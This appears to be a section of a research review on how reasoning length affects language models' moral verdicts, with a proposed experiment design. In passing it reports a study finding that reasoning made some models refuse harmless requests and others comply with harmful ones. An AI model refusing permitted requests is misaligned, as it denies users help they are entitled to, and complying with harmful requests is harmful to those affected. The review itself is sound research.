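### Moral verdicts with more and less reasoning

Reasoning seems to change few moral verdicts. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios, both with reasoning on and with it off or at a minimum. The verdict changed in 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5. Claude used only 33 reasoning tokens on average, which left little opportunity for its verdicts to change, but Gemini used 532 and its verdicts changed just as rarely. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since repeated runs in the same setting gave different verdicts on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

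The models changed the moral theory they cited more often than their verdict. On 21 scenarios where they disagreed without reasoning, reasoning brought them somewhat closer together, although Madur notes that the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Reasoning also led them to disagree on four scenarios where they had been unanimous. With reasoning, three of the models answered more consistently across versions of a scenario that differed only in details such as a person's race or religion. This is weak evidence of improvement, because it comes from only ten sets of scenarios and a model can be consistently wrong.

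Other studies find that reasoning changes how firmly a model answers or what arguments it gives. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models answered the trolley problem more decisively than its other models but were not more utilitarian. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that six reasoning models gave more consequentialist justifications than similar models without reasoning training. These results are compatible because the first concerns verdicts and the second concerns justifications. Both studies compare different models, so the differences may come from training rather than from how long a model reasons about a particular case.

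*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) has a better control. It studied two models that sometimes acted against their own moral judgement. Asking them to think about what was at stake before acting moved their choices back towards that judgement more than having them spend the same token budget restating the situation. The content of the reasoning therefore mattered as well as its length. On one model, simply naming the relevant moral norm produced about a third of the effect.

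### A changed answer and a better one

Most of the successful predictors learned from problems with known answers. A researcher can mark a maths solution right or wrong, then train a probe to detect the cases where reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one. Madur's scenarios have no answer key. Suppose a model changes its verdict in nine of a hundred cases. Reasoning did some good if six changes are improvements and three are mistakes, but did harm if those numbers are reversed. A predictor that identified all nine cases in advance would be equally accurate either way, and would lead to the same extra reasoning.

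*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) measured how often models complied with harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones. None of the models it tested consistently improved on both when they reasoned. Three tended to become too compliant and one too cautious. Someone who counted only one kind of error would have wrongly concluded that reasoning clearly helped or clearly hurt.

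Agreement with human labels can substitute for an answer key. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that explicit reasoning raised the accuracy of twelve models on four moral datasets, measured by agreement with the datasets' labels. If De Sabbata and colleagues' reward used such labels in place of correct answers, the model would learn when reasoning makes its answers more likely to match the labelers' judgments. This is reasonable for cases on which almost everyone agrees after reflection, but in contested cases it would measure improvement by agreement with a common opinion.

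*MoReBench* (2025) instead scores the quality of the argument. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria written by 53 experts, such as whether the reasoning mentions a particular consideration or weighs a particular trade-off. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and another language model judges which criteria a piece of reasoning meets. In a check on 30 cases, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets averaged almost the same score, 0.53 and 0.55. This suits a test that aims to be fair to different moral views, but it means the score can't show whether further reasoning led to a better decision.

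The benchmark also has a length-corrected version, partly because people have to settle moral dilemmas in limited time. It multiplies the average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average number of characters, so a model that writes twice as much must score twice as high to get the same corrected score. The penalty for length is the same whether the case is an unappealing dinner or a shortage of medicine. To measure the value of computation, the penalty would need to depend on how the delay affected the people waiting.

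There is little reason to assume that a predictor trained on maths would work on moral questions, though it might. *MoReBench* found that results on maths, code and science tests did not predict how well models reasoned about moral cases. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether their probes carry over from maths even to programming.

Hesitation might be another cue. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people often declined to choose between two patients when the considerations were closely balanced, while language models very rarely did. A system that extended its reasoning only when the model expressed doubt would therefore rarely extend it. More reasoning also would not help if the model only used it to defend a judgement it had already made. *CLASH* (2025), a study of high-stakes dilemmas, found that unsuccessful reasoning more often involved settling on a judgement early or sticking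 to an earlier perspective.

### A direct test

No published study seems to test directly whether anyone can predict when more reasoning will improve a moral decision. An experiment could test this in five steps.

1. Collect 2,000 cases. In half of them, state the moral principles in advance and make the difficulty lie in applying them, as when a nurse has to work out a child's dose, so that researchers can check the answer. Make the other half contested.
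2. Have a model decide each case many times, with no reasoning, with 500 tokens and with 5,000. Add a control in which it uses the same number of tokens to restate the facts.
3. When the verdict on a contested case changes, show both verdicts to judges who hold different moral views and have plenty of time. Hide the reasoning and its length, so that a long argument can't impress them, and ask which verdict is better and by how much.
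4. Train one predictor to forecast whether the verdict will change and another to forecast how much it will improve. Give both only the question and the model's internal state before it has written more than 100 tokens.
5. On new kinds of case, let each predictor choose which cases receive the long reasoning, with the same total budget. Compare the results with choosing at random and choosing by topic.

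If the second predictor produced better decisions than the first predictor and both comparisons, that would show that the *benefit* of moral reasoning is at least partly predictable in advance. If it did no better than choosing at random, premise 3 would look stronger for moral cases than for maths, at least for that model and those cues.

If reasoning changed only 5 per cent of verdicts in the contested half, 1,000 cases would yield about 50 changes, too few to train a predictor. The researchers should therefore include many cases on which models already disagree. They should also report the results separately for judges with different moral views. A predictor might work well by utilitarian standards and badly by Kantian ones, and an ambulance service that wanted to use it would first have to decide which standard to apply.
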